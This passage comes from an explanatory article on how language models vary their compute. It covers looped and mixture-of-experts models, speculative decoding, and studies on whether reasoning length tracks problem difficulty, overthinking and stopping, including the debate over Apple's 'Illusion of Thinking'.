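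The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, takes a related approach. It passes the last layer's list of numbers back to the first layer along with the chosen token, so the next token can build on much more of the previous calculation. A version with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. But its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions, so the reduction may not carry over to the models people use.

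### Do leading models vary their depth?

The news site The Information reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of the calculation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That could describe either two passes through a similar stack or one pass through a stack with up to twice as many layers. Raschka thinks that Astra probably uses looping, but that better training explains most of its improvement.

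Looping could help explain Astra's results on chains of facts. Suppose a model works out in its upper layers that the river is the Danube, but the weights that store the capitals along the Danube are in its lower layers. An ordinary forward pass has already gone through the lower layers by then, so the model can't use those weights. A second pass gives it another chance to look up the capitals. This is Subramani's hypothesis, and comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't test it because the two models differ in many other ways.

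Even if Astra loops, it may make the same number of passes for every token. Neither Pachocki's statement nor OpenAI's price per token shows whether it does.

One deployed model is known to vary its compute per token by a different method. Some experts in LongCat-Flash, which the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, return their input unchanged and so require no arithmetic. A token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, depending on how many of these experts the router selects. The average is about 27 billion, and the training process adjusts the router to keep it there. The number of parameters used therefore varies by less than a factor of two between tokens, and its average varies much less between long texts, while the number of reasoning tokens can vary a hundredfold or more.

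### Speculative decoding

Most of the variation in how fast a deployed model writes is unrelated to depth. In speculative decoding, the method behind DeepSeek's drafting module, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens. The main model checks them in one forward pass, as if they were part of a prompt, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own. The rule for accepting tokens gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had written every token itself.

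Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, who later studied prompt repetition, were among the inventors of this method. In their analysis from 2022, if the draft model makes g guesses and the main model accepts each with probability a, one pass produces on average

**(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a) tokens.**

With five guesses, that is 4.7 tokens per pass when a is 0.9 and 2.0 when a is 0.5. In both cases the main model processes six tokens per pass, the five guesses and the token before them, so it does about 1.3 times as much arithmetic per output token as ordinary decoding when a is 0.9, and 3 times as much when a is 0.5. Both can still be faster than ordinary decoding, because the server fetches the weights only once per pass.

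Liu and Li (2026), in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, measured how many guesses the main model accepts in practice. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on school mathematics, programming and chat, with the main model checking eight tokens per pass. With a single chain of guesses, where one mistake makes all later guesses useless, each pass yielded 2.4 to 2.8 tokens on average. A tree of guesses, which includes alternatives at some positions, raised the average to between 2.8 and 3.4. The main model therefore processed roughly two to three tokens for each one it kept.

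The extra checking helps less on a busy server, where a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units occupied. DeepSeek's latest drafting system, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also uses, therefore sets the number of guesses to check based on the draft's confidence and how busy the server is. As a result, the compute for an output token can depend on what other users are doing.

The difficulty of a problem doesn't determine how predictable the text of its answer is. A story about a cat is easy to write, but the next word is hard to guess because many words would fit. A solution to a hard mathematics problem may consist largely of standard phrases and copied formulas, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that a very small model could predict more than 90% of the tokens in correct solutions. Speculative decoding generates those passages quickly. The draft model is more likely to be wrong at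 the step that determines whether the solution works. When it is wrong, the main model chooses the token itself, using the same layers as for any other token.

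## Do reasoning models write more when a problem is harder?

Reasoning models usually write more when a problem is harder, provided it resembles the problems they trained on. But the correlation is loose, and part of it arises because harder problems tend to involve more steps. Researchers also disagree about its cause.

### Human solving time

The best-known evidence for the link is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). Andrea de Varda, a neuroscientist at MIT, and four colleagues compared the time people took to solve problems with the number of reasoning tokens a model wrote for the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens instead of timing the model because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on how much work it does.

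The people and the model, DeepSeek-R1, worked on seven kinds of problem: sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, checks on whether statements are consistent, questions about order (such as who is tallest), judgments about causes in short stories, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

Within each task, models tended to write longer reasoning for problems that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.57, according to de Varda's (2025) summary of the results. If both measures follow a bell curve, then for two problems picked at random from the same task, the one that takes people longer also gets the longer reasoning about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is slightly stronger than the one Bai and colleagues found between coding agents' token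 use and developers' time estimates.

Average reasoning length matched average human time much more closely across whole tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. Arithmetic was lowest on both measures and ARC was highest. With only seven tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to almost 1, but even 0.8 would be high. When de Varda and colleagues pooled all the individual problems, the correlation was 0.92. Most of that must come from differences between tasks, because the correlation within each task was far lower.

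Some of the results behind the average of 0.57 are also weak. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalysed the published data for three of the tasks, using several open reasoning models. On the ARC puzzles, the rank correlation between human time and reasoning length was only 0.16 to 0.30 across five models. At that level, if one puzzle takes people longer than another, the model also reasons longer on it about 55 to 60% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, the correlation between output length and human time was about zero. This could mean that training models to reason created the link between length and human time, but DeepSeek-V3 solved only 18 of the 400 puzzles, so the length of its answers may not mean much.

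### Small changes to a sum

Arithmetic allows a more exact test because researchers can change one feature of a problem and keep the rest the same. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that require carrying with sums that don't (such as 27 + 15 and 21 + 15), problems that have three numbers with problems that have two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. They made each comparison with problems written in digits and in words, and at low, medium and high effort, a setting that changes how much the model reasons.

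This gave 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the model wrote more tokens on average for the version that people find harder. The exception was gpt-oss-20b at high effort, which had almost equal averages for one-digit and two-digit numbers in words.

The 48 comparisons are not independent. The effort setting hardly affected the length of the reasoning on arithmetic, so Hu and Wang in effect ran about 16 comparisons three times each. The comparisons also draw on the same 168 problems. Still, chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent result.

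Carrying also slowed people significantly when the sum was written in digits but not in words. The larger model's reasoning lengths showed the same pattern, though the smaller model's did so less clearly. A model that wrote the same amount for every sum would not produce that difference.

Hu and Wang's other main finding is weaker. The correlation between reasoning length and human time was almost the same at all three effort settings, both within and between tasks. They conclude that training determines how a model distributes its tokens among problems and that the effort setting only imposes an upper limit. However, they had warned in advance that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change reasoning length, and on arithmetic it did not. On the other tasks the change was small, and their statistical tests were inconclusive.

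Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, using twelve problems from de Varda's study. They compared one-digit and two-digit sums written in digits. People took longer on the two-digit sums, while gpt-oss-120b wrote a similar number of tokens for both.

The two results are compatible. Hu and Wang used many more problems and mainly checked whether the average went up, while Vankov and colleagues asked whether it went up as much as it does for people. An increase can appear in nearly every comparison and still be far smaller than the human one. For compute, the size of the change matters more than its direction, and on simple arithmetic the increase is evidently small.

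### Longer tasks and harder tasks

Adding up fifty receipts takes longer than adding up five, but none of the additions is harder. Similarly, Redwood Research points out that a longer task takes more tokens even if the model works just as efficiently throughout. So if a model writes more for problems that take people longer, it may be because these problems are bigger, and not because the model works harder on the difficult parts.

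If a task has n steps and the model writes c tokens for each, it writes cn tokens in total. A bigger task has a larger n. Difficulty in a stricter sense would raise c, for example because the model tries three approaches to a step before one works.

Human solving time and a model's failure rate both depend on how many steps a problem has as well as how hard each step is. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, it fails 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks, even though the individual steps are no harder.

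*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) came closest to separating them. It used ten kinds of task that can be described as finite-state machines, devices that are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them according to their input. In the shuffled cups problem, for example, each possible order of the cups is a state, and each shuffle moves the machine to another state. Adding shuffles makes the task longer, while adding cups increases the number of possible states.

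For each model and task, Lee and colleagues collected many responses, grouped them by length and found the length at which the model was most often right. They then measured how this best length changed with the number of steps and the number of states. Here are the correlations for some of the models.

| Model | Best length and number of steps | Best length and number of states |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
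| o3-mini | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | −0.88 |
| Average of all eleven models | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The best length grew with the number of steps in every model. It usually grew much less with the number of states, though this varied widely between models. One model had a correlation of −0.88 with the number of states, and without it the average would be 0.34. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may use shortcuts to avoid representing every state.

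These are the lengths at which the models did best, not the lengths they typically wrote. They also come from natural variation, so a response may be longer than the best length because the model made a mistake and went back, and cutting it short would not necessarily have made it right. Lee and colleagues estimated the best length from the number of steps and states, then kept only the responses close to it. This raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0%, though one small model did not improve.

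Much of the other evidence for a link between difficulty and response length also concerns problem size. Zhang and colleagues made questions harder by repeating the same update, so their results show that most reasoning models wrote more when a question had more steps. The Decoder covered the study under the title *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, which describes the exception in the study better than the general result. According to the article, the researchers built their benchmark from only 40 starting tasks and tested no proprietary models because of the cost.

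Grid size may also explain part of the correlation of 0.97. People solve an ARC puzzle by filling in a grid, and the time they take includes the editing. In the data that Han-yu Wang analysed, the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. A larger grid takes a person longer to fill in, and a model that writes out the grid as text needs more tokens for it, even when the rule is no harder to find.

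Problem size explains only some of the differences in how much the models write. In Hu and Wang's comparisons, the number of operands had one of the most reliable effects, and each extra operand adds a step. But the models also wrote more for subtraction than for addition, although subtracting one number from another takes about as many steps as adding them.

### A model trained on mazes

If a model learns during training how much to write for each kind of problem, it might write the wrong amount for a new kind. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* with a small model whose training data they controlled completely.

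Palod and colleagues chose a task with an exact measure of difficulty: finding a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The A* algorithm solves such mazes by keeping a list of cells it could explore next. Each cell's score is its number of steps from the start plus an estimate of its distance to the goal, and the algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score. Harder mazes take more operations. They had the algorithm write down every operation, so the length of the resulting text was proportional to the difficulty of the maze.

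They then trained a 380-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* text and solution. The model learned to write an A*-style search before giving a path, much as a reasoning model writes its working before the answer. Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes.

On new mazes generated by the same method, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its search roughly matched the number of operations A* needed. The two matched much less closely on mazes generated by several other methods, and not at all on one type made in the style of an earlier project called Searchformer.

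The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, even though a person can see a path across an empty grid immediately. In some of the easiest cases, it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens and never gave a valid path.

An empty grid was so difficult for the model because its training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which creates exactly one route between any two cells. The model had never seen open space or had to choose between equally good routes. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem requires.

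### Does the maze result apply to reasoning models?

Palod and colleagues caution that the training of models like DeepSeek-R1 rewards the final answer and does not directly score the reasoning tokens, so there is little reason to expect the number of those tokens to adapt to the problem.

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty should make a model write more on hard problems that it can solve, but it does nothing to keep responses short on easy ones. Suppose a model needs about 2,000 reasoning tokens to solve a hard problem. If it stops after 500, it will probably give a wrong answer and get no reward, so training favours longer reasoning on that problem. On an easy problem that needs only 50 tokens, the model gets the same reward whether it writes 50 or 2,000.

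The maze model had no such pressure, because it learned to copy texts whose length the A* algorithm had determined, and its training never depended on whether its own searches found a path. If it learned what a search looks like better than how to search, we would expect it to fail in this way on unfamiliar mazes.

Some direct evidence suggests that imitation weakens the link. Hu and Wang describe an earlier study that compared reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with smaller models trained to imitate them. The imitators still wrote long reasoning, but the average correlation between its length and human solving time fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The maze result therefore probably exaggerates the problem for models like DeepSeek-R1, though it may be fairly accurate for models trained to imitate other models.

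The low success rate is another reason for caution. A model that fails on 95 of 100 problems is not really solving that kind of problem, so its output length is weak evidence of how it allocates compute across problems. Unfamiliar problems that a model does solve would be better evidence. The maze model was also trained only on mazes of one type, whereas a large model's training data includes text about many kinds of maze and ways to search them.

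None of this proves that large reasoning models do better on unfamiliar problems. De Varda and colleagues used standard types of problem, and similar ones very likely appear in the models' training data. Their high correlations are what Palod and colleagues would predict for familiar problems. Outsiders can't easily build a better test, because they don't know exactly what DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b trained on.

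### Do the extra tokens help?

Vankov and colleagues' main criticism of de Varda's study is about causation. They argue that if reasoning length reflects the work a problem requires, making the model reason less should lower its accuracy and making it reason more should raise it. To test this, they changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b on six of de Varda's tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks.

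They propose a simpler explanation for the correlation. Developers have trained reasoning models on data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions, so the models may have learned to write more when a problem resembles the harder ones, whether or not the extra text is useful.

Other work suggests that much of the reasoning is unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. They tested leading open models on mathematics questions and found that 30 to 60% of the reasoning steps had very little causal effect on the answer.

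But some of Vankov and colleagues' tasks are too easy to be a strong test. In Han-yu Wang's analysis, the reasoning models scored so close to 100% on arithmetic that there was nothing to compare, and each made only five to eight mistakes on the questions about order. If a model can already solve nearly every problem without reasoning, more reasoning can't improve its score much. Reasoning helps a great deal on harder problems, such as the competition problems in Greenblatt's tests.

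The experiment also tests whether length affects accuracy, but the claim about compute requires only that difficulty affects length, because a token takes the same number of FLOPs whether or not it is useful. If Vankov and colleagues are right about the training data, models still use more compute on hard problems of familiar kinds than on easy ones, but some of that compute is wasted.

De Varda and colleagues replied to this letter and to two others in the same journal, in an exchange that Hu and Wang summarise. One critic, Dujmović, compared a bird to a car to argue that two systems can produce similar measurements without working in the same way. De Varda and colleagues answered that the correlation is real and worth explaining, and that it concerns what a good solver must do to solve the problems, not the particular steps it takes. They also accepted that more evidence is needed.

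The other critic, Y. Hu, suggested that reasoning tokens may be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without faithfully recording how it reached the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text doesn't have to be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking. They had already noted that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

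The reply to Vankov and colleagues maintained that reasoning tokens are linked to accuracy and that their number reflects important features of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang took their arithmetic comparisons from this reply. Like the reply, they describe the long answers to questions like 2 + 2, which Vankov and colleagues had criticised, as an effect limited to trivial problems.

### Successful and failed attempts

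When different problems are compared, the harder ones may also be bigger. Han-yu Wang avoided this by comparing people who attempted the same ARC puzzle. On average, those who solved a puzzle took about 27% longer than those who failed the same puzzle. Some of those who failed made only a few edits, so they may have given up early.

The reasoning models showed the opposite relationship. Across all the ARC puzzles, their failed attempts were about twice as long as their successful ones. Part of this gap arises because failures are more common on hard puzzles, but failed attempts were still longer when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. In the judgments about short stories, failed attempts were about 39% longer than successful attempts at the same problem.

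On the questions about order, the models' correct attempts were longer than their wrong ones when Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter when Wang analysed the models and people together on the problems they shared. Each model made so few mistakes that neither result is reliable.

A model's reasoning length therefore depends partly on how the attempt is going. Failed ARC attempts contained more words like "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of the same length, and failed attempts at the questions about order were more repetitive. A model that can't find the answer often keeps searching, and this alone would make it write more on problems it often fails. On the hardest puzzles, however, some models write less.

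Wang had only one attempt per model for each problem, so these comparisons are between different models. They account for some models generally writing more than others, but they can't show whether a single model writes more in its failed attempts at a problem than in its successful ones. Testing that would require running the same model on the same problem many times.

### What the two sides dispute

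The two sides largely agree that response length correlates with difficulty. Vankov and colleagues offer an explanation for it, and Palod and colleagues found a similar correlation in their own model on familiar mazes. The correlation may be enough, whatever its cause, to estimate how much compute a set of ordinary problems will take. Dividing a fixed number of tokens among questions also requires knowing whether more tokens would improve the answers.

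The dispute about cause is partly about what counts as responding to difficulty. A model that has learned to write more when a problem looks hard is responding to difficulty, as long as the problems that look hard really are hard. The two explanations make different predictions only when a problem's appearance doesn't match its difficulty. The questions about 341550071728320 and 341550071728321 are a simple example, since a model that judged only by a question's general appearance would write about the same amount for both.

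A pair like that is too simple to prove much, because a model can learn from ordinary school mathematics that a number ending in zero is not prime. A better test would use a new kind of problem with a known number of steps, in versions that look equally hard but differ in difficulty. It would also make each step harder while keeping the number of steps the same, and count correct and failed attempts separately. The studies described here each do part of this, but none does all of it with a large reasoning model, and all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. How current models divide their tokens among truly unfamiliar problems is an open question.

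## Do models stop when they have reasoned enough?

A model that writes more on harder problems can still write too much on nearly all problems, or too little on the hardest. To tell whether a model stopped at the right point, researchers have to estimate how much reasoning it needed and compare that with how much it wrote.

In the best-known example of excessive reasoning, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models what 2 plus 3 is (*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*). QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, had the answer after 39 tokens. It then worked out the sum twelve more times, using methods that included subtraction, binary and Roman numerals, and stopped at 901 tokens.

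To measure this overthinking, Chen and colleagues split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer, and counted the tokens up to the first correct answer. For 2 plus 3, those tokens made up 4.3% of the response. They did the same for QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary school to competition level. The models usually wrote two to four solutions per problem. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already had it. On the easiest set, QwQ's first solution took up 39% of the response on average, so about three fifths of the computation for output tokens came after it.

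Both models wrote more tokens on the harder levels of MATH-500 but more solutions per problem on the easier ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest. This repeated checking narrowed the gap in compute between easy and hard problems.

Some of the checking was useful. In the remaining cases, up to 8%, the first solution was wrong and a later one was correct. A model has no answer key to distinguish these cases from the rest.

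### Cutting the reasoning short

Counting solutions finds only the answers that a model wrote down, and the model may be able to answer correctly well before it writes one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for that earlier point by interrupting the model.

They first let the model write its full reasoning and split it into steps at the line breaks. They then cut the reasoning after every step, and also before the first one. At each cut they added a line beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which made the model answer at once. If aᵢ is the model's answer after i steps and y is the correct answer, the shortest sufficient reasoning has

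**τ = min { i : aᵢ = y } steps.**

Any reasoning after step τ is overthinking. It wastes compute, and it also does harm if the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one.

Most of their tests used questions about images, but they also ran two language models on the GPQA science questions and the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Immediate answer | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct answer | Steps written | Steps up to that stop |
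|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 | 29 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 | 31 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 | 30 |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 | 145 |

On GPQA, Qwen3 reached the right answer but then finished with a wrong one on 22.1% of the questions, and InternS1 did so on 20.3%. These questions account for the entire accuracy gap between letting the models finish reasoning and stopping them at the ideal point.

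These figures probably exaggerate how often a model had worked out the answer. The ideal stop uses the answer key, so a lucky guess at any cut counts as success. GPQA questions have four options, and eight independent random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time. Answers at neighbouring cuts are far from independent, but a response with 126 steps still has many chances to include a lucky guess.

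Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing can't be the main cause. Models later lost the correct answer on 24% of the free-form image questions they had solved at some point, and on 11% of the multiple-choice ones. If guessing were the main cause, the multiple-choice rate should be higher. However, the two formats used different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder. AIME is a better check because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. But Qwen3's AIME percentages are all multiples of one twelfth and InternS1's are all multiples of one eighteenth, so the results may rest on only 12 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1.

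Without an answer key, the gain in accuracy disappears. Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. On the image questions, this cut the average reasoning from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring only two steps cut the average to 5.1 and accuracy to 63.2%. A simple rule can save a lot of compute, but it can also stop the model on a wrong answer that it was about to correct.

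### The best budget for each level

Researchers can also set the length of reasoning in advance. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, gave two models with 32 billion parameters token budgets from 500 to 16,000. They cut off the reasoning when it reached the budget, and if a model began to finish earlier, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. Accuracy was highest with a budget of about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level of MATH-500 and about 7,500 on the hardest. These are the best single budgets for each level as a whole, so some problems within a level need much less and others need more.

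On AIME problems, the accuracy of a version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They read 80 of the changes from right to wrong and found that in 54, the model had explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it.

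Those counts can't be right as described. Zhou and colleagues list 142 changes to a right answer and 31 to a wrong one from 1,000 tokens onwards, which would be a net gain of 111 correct answers on a test with 60 problems. The fall in accuracy at the end also amounts to about half a problem. Their results are much better evidence for diminishing returns from longer reasoning than for a decline in accuracy.

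### How few tokens can a question take?

Cutting a model's reasoning short shows how much of it the model needed in its usual style, which may be wordy. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how far models can shorten the text itself. They tried 31 instructions, such as "Be concise", "Only use numbers or equations" and limits on the number of words. The models were from 2024 and had no special training in reasoning.

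GPT-4o got 42% of a set of university-style mathematics questions right when it gave only the answer, in about 10 tokens. It got 81% right with 586 tokens when told to think step by step, and 79% right with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. For most of the instructions tested, accuracy depended on how much the model wrote and hardly at all on whether it wrote bullet points, equations or Chinese.

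Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a token complexity, the minimum response length a given model needs to answer it. In the strict form of the hypothesis, the model is right if and only if its response is at least that long. For one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 responses fitted it. Across all the models and tests, such thresholds matched 90 to 97% of the outcomes.

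That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the outcomes. If the model always gets a question right, any threshold below its shortest response to that question also fits. Still, the thresholds give a rough idea of how much shorter responses could be. They estimate that GPT-4o could keep its accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 172 tokens instead of 635, if it wrote only as much as each question needed. Asking it to be concise reduced the average only to 505.

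### Why long reasoning often ends in a wrong answer

In Lee and colleagues' tests, longer responses were right more often. With reasoning models, longer responses are usually right less often, as they were on the ARC puzzles. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B reasoned longer when it was wrong than when it was right on all three problem sets it was tested on, but the paper also reports longer reasoning on harder MATH-500 problems.

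Difficulty alone can produce a strong link between length and error. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on each of 100 easy problems and gets 95 right, then writes 5,000 tokens on each of 100 hard problems and gets 40 right. Its wrong answers average about 4,650 tokens and its right answers about 1,830, even if length had no effect on whether it got any given problem right.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, demonstrated this kind of confound for a different signal. Other researchers had reported that a model's internal activity early in an attempt predicts whether the attempt will succeed. They measured this with a score called AUROC, the chance that a correct attempt ranks above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If λ is the share of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

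**AUROC overall = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems.**

With only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the score can't separate how an attempt is going from how hard the problem is. Bulut rebuilt one such predictor, which uses the model's internal state after four tokens. It scored 0.849 overall but 0.496 on comparisons between attempts at the same problem. A predictor that used only the model's success rate in other attempts at the problem scored 0.873 on 192,315 responses from DeepSeek-R1.

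Bulut did not test reasoning length, but the formula applies to any signal, so length needs the same check. *ShorterBetter* (2025) provides one, using two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones averaged 5,541 more tokens for one model and 5,910 more for the other. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that on the hardest level of the MATH problems, shorter responses to the same question were more often right. Differences in difficulty between problems therefore don't fully explain the link between longer responses and wrong answers.

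Even among attempts at the same problem, extra length doesn't necessarily cause errors. A model that can't find the answer often keeps generating reasoning, and an attempt that reaches the token limit without an answer is long and wrong.

Researchers have to vary response length to learn its effect. Bulut gave two small models fresh attempts at mathematics problems with different token budgets, excluding those the models could solve almost immediately. As the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved reliably rose from 0% to 79%, which shows that it had been short of tokens. Gemma-4's share barely changed, staying at 10 to 12%.

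### Changing course too soon

Shortening all reasoning would help on easy questions but hurt on hard ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) has an easy half that tests for too much reasoning and a hard half that tests for too little. Models that did no separate reasoning scored 81 to 97% on the easy half but 4 to 32% on the hard half.

A long response can also contain too little reasoning about the right idea. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In one of their examples, QwQ-32B-Preview started with an approach that could have solved the problem, dropped it after 411 tokens and went through 24 more lines of thought. It ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. Judged only by its length, the response would look like overthinking.

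Wang and colleagues split responses wherever the model changed approach, often at a word like "alternatively". They had two other models judge whether each line of thought could lead to the correct answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that could. On average, wrong responses had 225% more tokens than correct ones and changed approach far more often.

The 70% figure may be much too high. In a check of the method, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the lines of thought that led to wrong answers. If those errors were independent, a response with ten such lines of thought would have an 87% chance of having at least one approved.

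Wang and colleagues provided better evidence by making the model less likely to produce words that signal a change of approach. This improved accuracy on hard problems without retraining, so at least some of the changes had been premature. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that underthinking was more common on harder MATH-500 problems and in wrong answers, though difficulty may again explain part of the link with errors.

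### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most debated evidence that models stop too soon came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
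- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with similar models without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed almost every time on large ones.

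The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until near the size where their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most were far below their token limits, so harder puzzles in this range took less compute than easier ones. The drop in length was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The content of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning also changed with puzzle size. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the solution late, and on large ones it never did. Putting the full solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

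### Were the puzzles fair?

Lawsen (2025) published a widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply was indisputably right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that the original paper had counted failures on those puzzles against the models.

The other main objection was about answer length. At about 10 tokens per move, the full solution to a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens. A 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But the models failed well before that point, and an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models cut their answers short by choice, citing one model's output that gave avoiding an overly long answer as the reason for stopping. When Lawsen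 asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. However, the test had few trials, and the program is a textbook example that a model can reproduce without being able to carry out the 32,767 moves in the solution.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, too early for a limit on total output length to explain.

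A small, constant error rate per move doesn't explain it either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If it solved 95% of those puzzles and its error rate per move stayed the same, it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles. Its accuracy there was close to zero, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a somewhat newer model that current ones have long since overtaken. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks, and its tokens per request rose with the number of disks, then fell once the puzzle was too hard. Two copies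 of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on. Their token use stayed high even when they were failing, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Results on River Crossing were very different when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs without using many tokens. The solution for 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but it is easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is much shorter but very few sequences of moves are legal.

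## What sets the length of a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it produces an end-of-reasoning token. Training determines how likely that token is at each point, and a user can change that probability or force the model to stop. Nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a given question needs, so developers control length indirectly, for example by penalizing each token during training.

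### Rewards for the answer alone

According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response had the right format. A program can check a mathematics answer or run tests on code, so nobody has to read the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers also tried scoring the reasoning itself but found this didn't help.

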